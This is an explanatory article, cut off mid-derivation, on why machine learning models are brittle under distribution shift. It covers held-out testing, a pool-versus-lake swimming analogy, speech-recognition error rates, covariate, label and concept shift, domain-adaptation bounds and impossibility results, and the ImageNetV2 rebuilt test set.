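# Brittleness in machine learning: why models fail on inputs unlike their training data

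## Training, testing and the champion swimmer in a lake

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots all depend on it. Such programs often perform very well on data that resemble their examples and much worse on data that differ only a little, a weakness that researchers call brittleness. The reasons begin with how developers train these programs and how they usually test them.

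### From examples to a model

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. A speech recogniser, for example, turns sound into text. The text it produces from a given recording depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function, and there are usually a great many of them. *Recognizing long-form speech using streaming end-to-end models* (Narayanan, Prabhavalkar and colleagues at Google, 2019) describes a recogniser with 120 million parameters.

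Training sets the parameters. The developer collects pairs of inputs and correct answers, here recordings with their transcripts, and chooses a loss, which is a number that is large when the model's output is far from the correct answer and small when it is close. A common loss is −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the correct transcript y for a recording x. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. For each batch of examples, a learning algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, then makes those changes. Narayanan and colleagues used this kind of loss and batches of 4,096 examples. Every batch comes from the collected recordings, so training does not measure the loss on any others. After many rounds the average loss is low, and the developer usually freezes the parameters.

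The model can use the probability it computes for an answer as a confidence score. The model's parameters produce this score, so a score of 95% does not mean that anyone has checked the answer. A model that sorts photographs into cats and dogs typically divides 100% between those two labels, even when the photograph shows a fish. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same fish example to illustrate that even the most sophisticated systems fail on inputs that differ meaningfully from their training data.

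A language model takes text as input and gives a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. To write, a program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Today's chatbots are large language models with further training, and several recent speech recognisers use a language model to produce their transcripts.

### What a held-out test measures

A model with millions of parameters can have a low loss on its training examples and still do badly on everything else. Developers therefore set aside a random part of their data before training, perhaps a tenth. They train the model on the rest, then count its errors on the part they held out.

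Testing on held-out examples relies on an assumption about where the data come from. A distribution is the pattern of which inputs and correct answers occur, and how often. Statisticians call examples independent and identically distributed (IID) when each is a separate draw from the same distribution. If the held-out examples and all future inputs are IID draws from one distribution P, the error rate on the held-out examples is a fair estimate of the error rate on future inputs, and the estimate becomes more precise with more held-out examples. With 10,000 held-out examples and a measured error rate of 5%, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so the developer can be nearly sure that the true rate lies between 4.5% and 5.5%.

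That certainty applies only to P. Deployment is the use of a trained model on real inputs, after training and testing. Those inputs may come from a different distribution, Q. The calculation does not involve Q, so a larger held-out set from P would not help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speech recogniser gets 3% of words wrong in quiet rooms and 60% wrong in moving cars, and that 2% of the words in the collection come from cars. The held-out test gives an error rate of 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 4.1%. Customers who do half their talking in cars will get an error rate of 31.5%, even though the model's parameters are the same and the test was done correctly.

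On the forum LessWrong, *distributional shifts* traces some of the confusion to the word "generalise". Theorists can sometimes use the IID assumption to prove that a method generalises well, but people who say that a model in daily use generalises well mean that it works on new data with a somewhat different distribution.

Test data can also fail to be independent of the training data. Two clips of one speaker share a voice, and often a microphone and a subject, so a test clip can be easier when the training data include the same person. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a widely used copy of VoxPopuli, a public test built from European Parliament recordings, 40% of the speakers in the test portion also appear in the training portion.

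### The swimmer

A swimmer has trained for ten years in one indoor pool and has won every race there. The water is warm, still and clear to the bottom, lane lines keep her straight, and there is a wall every 25 metres. Then someone asks her to cross a lake, where the water is cold, there are waves and no lane lines, and she can see perhaps a metre ahead. Her victories are good evidence about how she will do in her next pool race but little evidence about how she will do in the lake.

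The pool stands for the training distribution, and the technique she developed there stands for the model's parameters. Her time on the coach's clock is the loss, which training is meant to reduce. A race in the same pool is the held-out test, because it is a new event under the same conditions. The lake is deployment. Its cold, waves, murk and missing lane lines are a distribution shift, which is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs in deployment.

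Kjendlie, Pedersen and colleagues (2013), in *Can You Swim in Waves?*, measured something similar in 11-year-olds by giving them the same tests in calm and in unsteady water. Those who finished 200 metres in both conditions did 8% worse in the waves, and weaker swimmers, who managed only 50 metres, did 14% worse. Performance fell by 16% for a diving entry, 21% for a rolling entry and 24% for floating. According to van Duijn, Cocker and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of water safety competencies*, the study covered 66 children and simulated waves of 30 to 40 centimetres in a pool, so the children met only one feature of open water.

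A study in an actual lake found a larger drop in performance. Jon Sundan, Håvard Lorås and Monika Haga of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology tested children in a pool and in a lake. About 8 in 10 counted as proficient swimmers in the pool and about 3 in 10 in the lake, as Norwegian SciTech News reported in *Does being a proficient swimmer mean you are safe in the water?*. The group was small, with 83 children aged nine and ten, according to ScienceBlog's *Pool Skills Don't Equal Water Safety, Study Finds*. The results of the two studies may be closer than their figures suggest, because a pass mark can turn a moderate decline into a large change in the number who pass.

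Neither study tested champions, and van Duijn and colleagues knew of no study that compared adults' water-safety skills across settings. Elite swimmers may well cope in open water. *Evaluation of Race Pace Using Critical Swimming Speed* (2025) notes that open-water competitors often train in pools, and that a growing number of swimmers do well in both open water and long-distance pool events. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that pool times alone are not enough to establish how someone will swim in a lake, which has to be tested in a lake.

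The analogy also fails in an important way, because a person usually notices that she is in a lake. She feels the cold, slows down, lifts her head to find the shore and perhaps turns back. *The teaching swimming for understanding framework* (2026) describes transferring skill to new water as adapting behaviour to the setting rather than repeating the same movement. A model with frozen parameters applies the same arithmetic to every input and returns an output of the same form. No step checks whether the input resembles the training data unless developers add one, such as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. People are not perfect at this either. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that success in a pool may make swimmers overconfident and lead them to take greater risks outdoors.

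Another difference is that anyone can see that a lake is not a pool, whereas a model may fail because of changes that people hardly notice. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) described image models that were brittle under shifts that do not challenge humans, and CSET observes that people cannot always guess which inputs will count as different for a model.

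### A speech recogniser from 2019

Narayanan and colleagues trained the recogniser with 120 million parameters on about 56,000 hours of voice-search audio, mostly short spoken queries, and tested it on five kinds of recording. They measured its word error rate (WER), which is the number of words that the transcript drops, adds or gets wrong, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. They then trained a second version on voice search, speech recorded at a distance from the microphone, telephone speech and YouTube audio.

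| Test recordings | Average length | WER after training on voice search only | WER after training on four kinds of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search | 7.6 seconds | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Telephone speech | 4.7 seconds | 17.5% | 7.9% |
| Audiobook in a synthetic voice | 65.6 seconds | 49.0% | 4.7% |
| Call-centre conversations | 220.4 seconds | 58.0% | 34.7% |
| YouTube videos | 319.0 seconds | 69.1% | 12.0% |

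Most of the YouTube failure came from dropped words, which made up 65.4 of the 69.1 points. On long and unfamiliar audio, the first version mostly produced its "blank" symbol, which adds no text, and moved on to the next slice of sound. The resulting transcript would have been missing most of its words, with nothing to mark the gaps.

YouTube clips sounded different from voice search clips and were about forty times as long. The engineers partly separated these two causes by still training on voice search alone, but carrying the network's internal memory over from one clip to the next to imitate long recordings. The error rate fell from 49.0% to 16.2% on the synthetic audiobook, but only from 69.1% to 61.7% on YouTube. Length seems to explain much of the failure on the audiobook and, as far as this remedy can show, little of the failure on YouTube.

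As training went on, errors on the voice-search test kept falling while errors on the unfamiliar recordings rose, so the test did not reveal the problem. In one run, the model's error rate on YouTube was 34.5% partway through training and above 60% at the end.

The wider training set helped a great deal, though the 12.0% error rate on YouTube should be read with caution because the training data by then included YouTube. On call-centre conversations, which the training data did not include, the error rate was still 34.7%. *AI is brittle*, a December 2019 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, estimated that human transcribers would differ on such material by only a few words in a hundred. It also calculated that the full 288,000 hours of training audio would take about 197 years to hear at four hours a day. People do well across such settings with far less experience and little or no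 specific training.

A follow-up paper, *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio* (2020), reported a worse case, in which a recogniser trained on audiobooks had a WER of 99.8% on YouTube audio. Remedies that included transcribing long recordings in overlapping pieces reduced this to 33.0% without training on any YouTube audio.

### Speech recognition since then

By 2021 the best error rate on clean speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, was 1.4%, against an earlier estimate of 5.8% for people. Yet systems trained on LibriSpeech made far more errors than people did on other recordings. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) suspected that the comparison was unequal because the people had little or no practice on recordings like LibriSpeech's, while the machines had a great deal. They compared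 two models that both had an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech. The one trained for LibriSpeech averaged 29.3% on thirteen other test sets. The other, OpenAI's Whisper, was trained on 680,000 hours of varied internet audio and averaged 12.8%.

Error rates have fallen further. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking with figures updated to 27 March 2026, lists a best average error rate of 5.42% on short English clips and 7.32% on long recordings. Its test sets differ from those Google used in 2019, so the gap between the two sets of results doesn't measure improvement, but error rates near 69.1% are no longer typical of leading systems on long recordings.

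The nearest recent match to the call-centre test is *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026), from the speech-technology company AppTek. It uses role-played service calls in fourteen English accents, which were unpublished until release, so models are less likely to have trained on them. The best open model had a WER between 7.4% and 8.3%, depending on how the testers split the audio. Its errors ranged from 4.7% on Australian speakers to 11.1% on Scottish ones. Most of the calls took place in quiet homes over an internet connection, so calls over real telephone lines may be harder to transcribe.

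Public scores may also overstate how well the leading systems perform. When Lebryk and colleagues, who work at the voice-AI company Hume AI, silenced a spoken number in a test recording, high-scoring open models sometimes still transcribed the correct number. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same company, found that accents, emotion, noise and conversation expose failures that clean-speech tests miss. Some of the old sensitivity to length also remains. In the AppTek test, a later version of Whisper, Large v3, had a WER of 10.7% when people had cut the calls at natural boundaries and 42.9% when a program cut the same calls every 30 seconds.

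## How deployment data can differ from training data

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the distribution changes, because a developer can rely only on the part that stays the same. When Google's speech recogniser was used on YouTube audio, the recordings were longer and sounded different than in its training data, but the correct transcript of any given recording did not change. Other shifts change how common each answer is, or which answer is correct.

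### Kinds of shift

Let P(x, y) be the probability that the training distribution produces input x together with correct answer y, and let Q(x, y) be the same probability in deployment. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is how often input x occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct answer to it. P(y) is how often y is the correct answer overall, and P(x|y) is how often input x occurs among the inputs whose correct answer is y.

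Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, P(y|x), stays the same. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that a company trains on its current users' email and then offers to a new user. People generally agree on what is spam, but each receives a different range of messages.

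Under label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. For instance, far more coughing patients have influenza in January than in July, but the illness produces the same symptoms in both months.

Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes. The new email user may want the shop newsletters that earlier users marked as spam, so the same message now has a different correct answer. Concept shift can also occur because the input omits something that affects the outcome. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) considers a traffic-light controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic patterns change, the same count can be followed by a very different queue a minute later, perhaps because more vehicles are on their way.

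Many datasets are mixtures of subgroups, and the mixture can change while each subgroup stays as it was. Suppose that a subgroup makes up a share π of the training distribution and a share ρ of deployment, and that a model has error rate e₁ on this subgroup and e₀ on everything else. Then

deployment error − training-distribution error = (ρ − π) × (e₁ − e₀)

For the invented speech recogniser that does badly in cars, the gap is (0.50 − 0.02) × (60 − 3), or about 27 percentage points. The gap is zero if the mixture stays the same or the model does equally well on both subgroups.

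The formula is easier to use after the deployment data arrive than before. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint by an independent researcher, applied it to 25 years of global share indices, with calm and crisis periods as the subgroups. A penalty calculated from the proportion of crisis periods that later occurred correlated fairly well with the actual gaps (rank correlation 0.73). An estimate from the training data alone showed no significant correlation, because an accurate one would have required a forecast of how often crises would occur.

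A model can also change the data it will later receive. A traffic-light controller affects the queues that its sensors count next, and spammers reword the messages that a filter blocks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, discusses an example from chatbot training. Developers fit a scoring model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Strong training of this kind can make the chatbot's answers unlike the ones people compared, so that little evidence supports their scores. Developers cannot fully collect such data before deployment, because its distribution depends on which model they deploy.

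Real shifts often combine several kinds. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism that covariate shift alone and label shift alone are too simple for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift in which one follows the other. Concept shift is hard to define in general, since P(y|x) has no meaning for an input that never occurs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes a measure that avoids gaps in earlier definitions. It pairs training inputs with deployment inputs in a way that keeps the total distance between paired inputs small, then compares the answers within each pair.

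A developer cannot simply look up which kind of shift has occurred. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, point out that no statistical check can verify covariate shift. According to Zhao, the most common mistake is to name a shift without asking whether the part that should stay the same actually does.

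### One detector at two prevalences

Label shift can make a model's output much less reliable even when the model works exactly as it did in testing. Suppose that a program reads scans for signs of a disease. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it raises an alarm for 90% of people who have the disease. Its specificity is 95%, so it raises no alarm for 95% of people who do not. The developers tested it on a collection in which half the people had the disease, and a clinic now uses it for screening, where the prevalence is 2%. For 10,000 people in each setting, the results are:

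| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 4,500 | 180 |
| False alarms | 250 | 490 |
| Missed cases | 500 | 20 |
| Healthy people with no alarm | 4,750 | 9,310 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 94.7% | 26.9% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 92.5% | 94.9% |

Nearly three in four alarms are now false. The clinic sees 49 healthy people for every person with the disease, so the 5% of healthy people who trigger an alarm outnumber the 90% of sick people who do. Overall accuracy has risen slightly, so a developer who watched only that figure would see an improvement. The absence of an alarm is also more reassuring, because the share of people without an alarm who have the disease has fallen from 9.5% to 0.2%.

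If the clinic can assume that label shift is the only change, it can calculate the new prevalence without diagnosing anyone. With prevalence π, the program raises an alarm for a share 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) of people. That share was 47.5% in testing. In the clinic it is 6.7%, so π = 2%.

A faulty scanner could produce the same alarm rate. If half the people in the clinic had the disease and the program recognised only 8.4% of them, it would also raise an alarm for 6.7% of people. About 63% of those alarms would be true, and nearly half of the people with no alarm would have the disease. The clinic should respond to these two situations in opposite ways, but it cannot tell from the alarm rate alone which one it is in.

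### A bound on deployment error

Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how bad deployment error can be, whichever kind of shift occurs. It applies to models that sort inputs into two classes. Let H be the set of rules that a training method can choose from, and let h be any rule in it. Write ε_P(h) for the error rate of h on the training distribution and ε_Q(h) for its error rate in deployment. Then

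ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

A held-out test gives a good estimate of ε_P(h).

The distance d(P, Q) measures how differently the rules in H can behave on the two sets of inputs. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of deployment inputs. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is ½ d(P, Q). Measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers for the inputs. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier does no better than chance, the estimate of ½ d(P, Q) is 0, and if it separates them perfectly, the estimate is 1.

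The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_P + ε_Q that any single rule in H achieves. It is large when no rule in H works well on both distributions, as when the new user's idea of spam contradicts everyone else's.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the best joint rule. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or the two disagree, so ε_Q(h) is at most ε_Q(h\*) plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher than it is on training inputs. There, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate is at most ε_P(h) + ε_P(h\*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because ε_P(h\*) + ε_Q(h\*) is λ.

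The resulting bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose that a model has 5% error on the training distribution, that λ is 3%, and that a classifier distinguishes training inputs from deployment inputs with 80% accuracy. The estimate of ½ d(P, Q) is then 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 60%, and the bound on deployment error is 68%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from guessing at random between two classes.

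The distance between the training and deployment distributions can be a poor guide to whether a model will fail, partly because it includes differences that have nothing to do with the task. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a model that learns to distinguish cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. If that pixel is yellow in deployment, the distance can take its largest possible value, although no one would seriously expect a practical system to fail.

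Estimating the distance from a sample adds a further term, which depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 10,000 and a million inputs from each distribution, this term in the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues is about 220% before the other terms are added. Neural networks can have far higher VC dimensions. The distance is also impractical to compute for them, because it requires a search over all pairs of rules, and an incomplete search may underestimate it.

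The most serious difficulty is that a developer generally cannot estimate λ without correct answers for deployment inputs. With enough of those answers, the developer could measure the deployment error directly.

Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds of this general type and found that none of the original papers had calculated its whole bound. They then computed four bounds, two from the literature and two adaptations, for neural networks that classified handwritten digits and X-ray images. The conditions were favourable because there was covariate shift and training could have produced every kind of deployment input. All four were still vacuous, meaning they allowed an error rate of 100% or more. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to estimate where the parameters would end up and calculated the bound on the rest. The tightest also gave more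 weight to training examples that resembled deployment inputs. Useful guarantees are therefore possible, but these depend on assumptions that real deployments may not satisfy.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Better mathematics cannot remove the need for assumptions about how deployment data relate to training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on adults' records and then uses it for children as well. There are two possible worlds that differ only in which children have the disease. Any test results that mean a child has the disease in one world mean the child does not have it in the other. The adult records are the same in both worlds, so a training method has no basis for producing a different model in each. Any yes-or-no prediction for a child is therefore right in one world and wrong in the other. If children make up 30% of patients, the errors on children in the two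 worlds add up to 30% of all patients, so the model is wrong about at least 15% of all patients in at least one world.

More adult records would make no difference. Zhao proves this for any set of inputs with zero probability in training and positive probability in deployment.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that having deployment inputs without their answers is not enough to ensure that a model works in deployment, even if P(y|x) stays the same. In one example, the inputs are closely spaced points on a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, whose correct answer is always 0, and the deployment inputs are the even-numbered points, whose correct answer is always 1. Each available rule cuts the line at one place and answers 1 to the left of the cut and 0 to the right. Because the points alternate, any two rules disagree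 about equally often on both sets, so the distance between the sets, measured by these disagreements, is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both sets and so none changes its answer. Yet the rule that fits the training data best is wrong on almost every deployment input.

Here λ is close to 1 because no single cut suits both sets. The paper proves that covariate shift with a small distance does not guarantee success, and neither does covariate shift with a small λ. In either case, for every method and every amount of data, the correct answers can be assigned so that the conditions hold but the method still has, with a probability of at least one half, an error rate of at least 50%. A small distance and a small λ together are enough to guarantee success, with or without covariate shift.

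The argument also applies to safety tests. *Learning to Test* (2026) considers a test of whether a system will exceed a tolerated failure rate in deployment, when the share of deployment inputs outside anything observed so far is larger than that rate. A system that never fails and one that fails only on the unobserved inputs produce the same data, so a test that wrongly rejects the safe system 5% of the time can detect the unsafe one at most 5% of the time.

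The motivating example in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a model that learns five-digit addition perfectly and then fails on six-digit numbers. The paper proves that, when there are infinitely many possible inputs and more than two candidate rules, no fixed amount of training data is enough for every way of dividing the inputs between training and deployment. For yes-or-no rules, this is because at least two of any three rules must agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training data come only from those inputs, no amount of data will show which of the two rules is correct.

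Their standard is demanding because it requires the right answer on every possible input, though they add that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty. A proof that a model can go from short sums to longer ones therefore does not show that it can handle other changes.

### Assumptions proposed in recent theory

People make linking assumptions all the time without noticing. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle about such assumptions in 1946. In Aaronson and colleagues' retelling, which uses a later date, an object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green". The cat and dog photographs present the same problem. A rule that identifies cats correctly when the corner pixel is red, but calls them dogs when it is yellow, fits all the training data.

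Aaronson and colleagues propose preferring rules that depend on few features of the input. The rule "green" depends only on the type of stone, while "grue" also depends on the date. They prove that a rule with few features that fits enough training data will also do well in deployment if two conditions hold. The correct rule must also use few features, and the two distributions must match, at least approximately, on the features that either the correct rule or the learned rule uses. The inputs may differ in any other way. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed is (v + k log n)/ε, where n is the number of features, k is the number a rule may use, ε is the permitted error and v is the VC dimension of rules on k features. Squaring the number of available features only doubles the k log n part, so searching among many irrelevant features requires relatively few extra examples.

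This explains why a stray pixel usually does no harm, but the second condition is strong. A rule that relies on a photograph's background may also use few features, and the guarantee no longer holds if backgrounds change. The result also depends on what counts as a feature. Goodman argued that "green" would look complicated to people who had grown up with "grue", and a neural network may mix its input features in its first layer. The paper handles this mixing by extending the theorem to rules that depend on a few combinations of features.

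Another proposal is that the causes of the answer stay the same while other things vary. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that success across all possible environments requires some causal assumption, and compares this to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method can do well on every problem without prior knowledge. Knowing that a stable cause exists is not enough to identify it. Zhao observes that if a misleading cue is equally reliable in every training environment, the data do not reveal that it is unstable. Data from several sources can help. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) assumes only that some available rule has a reasonably low error across the sources, which need not resemble one another in other ways.

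Another line of work studies methods that can reject inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) compares two forms. In one, the model rejects individual inputs that seem to fall outside the training distribution. In the other, called testable learning with distribution shift, the method examines a sample of deployment inputs and either produces a model with a guarantee or rejects the whole sample. It must accept when the inputs have the same distribution as in training, so it cannot avoid errors by rejecting every sample. In the hospital example, such a method could reject the sample of new patients instead of making unreliable predictions about the children.

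Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens the error guarantee that comes with acceptance. The older guarantee allowed an error of λ, plus the best rule's error on the training distribution, plus a small margin. The new method checks that its model h disagrees with each rule f in H on deployment inputs no more often than f is wrong on training data, up to a small margin. This check needs no labeled deployment data, and it reduces the permitted error to λ plus the margin. If there is no shift and the best rule has an error of 4%, then λ is 8%, and the permitted error falls from 12% to 8%.

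These methods are still far from everyday use. For rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary, and training inputs that follow a bell-shaped distribution, the known running time grows roughly as the number of features raised to the power 1/ε². With a margin of 10%, that exponent is on the order of 100. The guarantee also contains λ, which Stavropoulos describes as unavoidable in the worst case. In the example of alternating points on a line, such a method could accept, because the available rules can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs. Its guarantee would then permit an error rate of nearly 100%, and detecting the errors would require correct answers from deployment.

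## What makes a model brittle

A model is brittle if a small change in its inputs, or in their distribution, causes a large loss of performance. A speech recogniser trained on English is not brittle just because it fails on Finnish, since the change in input is large. Nor is it brittle just because it gets one more word wrong in every thousand when the speaker sits near an open window, since the loss of performance is small.

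### Four models with different faults

The table gives invented accuracy figures for four models.

| Model | Training examples | Held-out examples | Slightly changed inputs | Greatly changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 70% | 70% | 69% | 60% |
| Overfitted | 99% | 70% | 69% | 60% |
| Gradually declining | 95% | 95% | 91% | 60% |
| Brittle | 95% | 95% | 62% | 60% |

The inaccurate model does poorly everywhere, so its accuracy has little room to fall. The overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur even in new draws from the same distribution, so an ordinary held-out test reveals its weakness. The other two models score the same on that test, and both are right 60% of the time on greatly changed inputs. Their scores differ only on inputs a short way from the training distribution.

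### From glass to expert systems

The term "brittle" comes from the study of materials. Glass is hard but snaps with almost no bending, while copper stretches a long way before it breaks. Engineers applied this contrast to whole systems. A brittle communication network works well until traffic or interference passes some limit and then collapses, whereas one that degrades gracefully slows down gradually. One definition of brittleness divides a system's performance within its limits (its hardness) by its performance beyond them (its ductility). By that measure, a system that never worked well is not especially brittle.

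People in artificial intelligence used the word "brittle" for expert systems, which attracted much of the field's commercial interest in the 1980s. An expert system stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written if–then rules about a narrow subject. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* gives the example of a program that covers one disease. Such a program would have no rules for other illnesses and no general medical knowledge to fall back on. The book's entry on brittleness also attributes it to designers' assumptions, such as the belief that users will always write grammatically, and to the limited range of the data used in machine learning.

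Engineers can look for gaps in hand-written rules. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares such rules with learned models, using automatic braking as an example. In conventional software, the designer decides how the car will respond to each sensor reading, and reviewers can check the code. A learned model produces its response to a new situation only when that situation occurs, after testing has finished.

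### Are neural networks reliable inside their limits and broken outside them?

In engineering, a brittle system is dependable within certain bounds and breaks readily beyond them. Lohn, then at Georgetown University, argued that neither is guaranteed for neural networks.

Lohn compared the error rates of image classifiers with industrial safety targets. In 2020 the best classifiers gave the right category as their first answer for somewhat under 90% of the test images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. A classifier that judges ten images a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour. To fail no more than once in a thousand hours, one of the least strict targets in aviation, it would need an accuracy of 99.999997%. The comparison is harsh because, as Lohn acknowledges, safety targets apply to whole systems, and engineers can build a reliable system from less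 reliable parts by adding backups. But it shows that a model can work well on its test set and still be far from reliable.

Lohn took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and damaged them in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covering parts of the picture, each at ten strengths. He then tested five existing networks on the damaged pictures without retraining them. In most cases accuracy fell as the damage grew, with no obvious sudden drop. How it fell depended on the type of damage and the network. For example, many small blocks scattered over a picture reduced accuracy more than one large block that hid the same area.

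Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. Its word error rate was 5.2% on clear audiobook recordings, compared with 5.8% for people. The rates rose to 14.9% and 8.2% on speakers with Commonwealth accents, and to 21.6% and 11.8% on real noisy recordings. Its error rate rose more than people's, but both the recogniser and people still got most words right. Lohn warns that the recogniser's training data may have included similar accents and noise.

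His evidence for gradual decline is good but limited. He did not test people on the damaged photographs, and he used a narrower range for two kinds of noise because the networks coped with them worse than people do. He also increased only one kind of damage at a time, so his tests do not show whether accuracy would still decline gradually when several things change at once. This can happen in deployment, as it did when Google's voice-search recogniser was used on YouTube audio.

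*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), a later comparison that did include people, measured how accurately they recognised distorted images and used their scores to grade the distortions. Models' accuracy fell broadly in line with people's, which supports Lohn's view. Under moderate distortion, however, people tended to fail on the same images as one another, and the models' mistakes matched theirs less closely. Models with an average accuracy similar to people's can therefore still fail in ways a person would not expect.

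### What counts as a small change

Whether a model is brittle depends on how one measures the change, and the usual measures can disagree.

The simplest way to measure how much an image has changed is to add up the changes to each pixel, or to take the largest change to any one pixel. This is precise, but it is a poor guide to whether the image's meaning has changed. Moving a photograph of a brick wall one pixel to the left alters many pixel values but makes no visible difference. Erasing the decimal point from a photographed price tag alters very few, yet the correct reading of the price becomes a hundred times larger.

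A second approach is to call a change small if it makes no difference to a person doing the task. This suits photographs and speech, because people decide the right answers. It costs more, since someone has to recruit and test people, and it helps little with data that nobody reads by eye, such as card transactions.

The third measures the distance between the training distribution and the new one. Lohn mentions several formulas but suspects that safety certifiers may have to settle for verbal grades, ranging from "in-distribution" to "very far" outside the training distribution. A mathematical distance can also be large for irrelevant reasons, as with the corner pixel in the cat and dog photographs.

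Anyone who calls a model brittle should therefore specify which changes they mean and who or what judged those changes small. The four cases that follow differ in these respects.

### A rebuilt test set

The mildest change is to draw a new test set by the same procedure as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 this way in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Like the original project, they used photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and they chose ones uploaded in a similar period. Paid online workers again looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a named object. The researchers then chose ten pictures for each of the 1,000 categories, matching the new pictures to the original ones by how often workers selected them. They also removed wrong labels by hand.

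Every model did worse on the new pictures. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on new test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

For the best model on the original test, the share of wrong answers rose from 17.1% to 27.8%. Yet the models stayed in almost the same order, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

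new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A gain of 10 points on the old test therefore went with a gain of about 11 on the new one.

Chance cannot explain the drop, because testing on 10,000 pictures measures each accuracy to within about one point. The evidence also counts against a more plausible explanation, overfitting to the test set. Researchers had spent years choosing designs partly by their scores on the same test pictures, so the scores might have reflected luck with those pictures. If so, later models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had more opportunity to benefit from that luck, but they lost slightly less than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues add that this does not rule out an effect that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

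"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes most of the accuracy drop on its new test set to the choice of pictures. On a set of the pictures that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower on a set with a somewhat lower selection rate, and 11.8 points lower on the set matched to the original's selection rate. All three sets came from the same pool and had correct labels.

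The matching may have made the new test harder. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so the measured selection rates are rough, and Flickr searches return many pictures that barely show the object. A new picture that seven in ten workers selected could be a poor one that scored well by chance, and that would happen more often among raw search results than among pictures already in ImageNet. Part of the drop may therefore come from a larger change in the pictures than the researchers intended.

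They also offer a simple model of why the scores form a line, though they do not claim it is the true explanation. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

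accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

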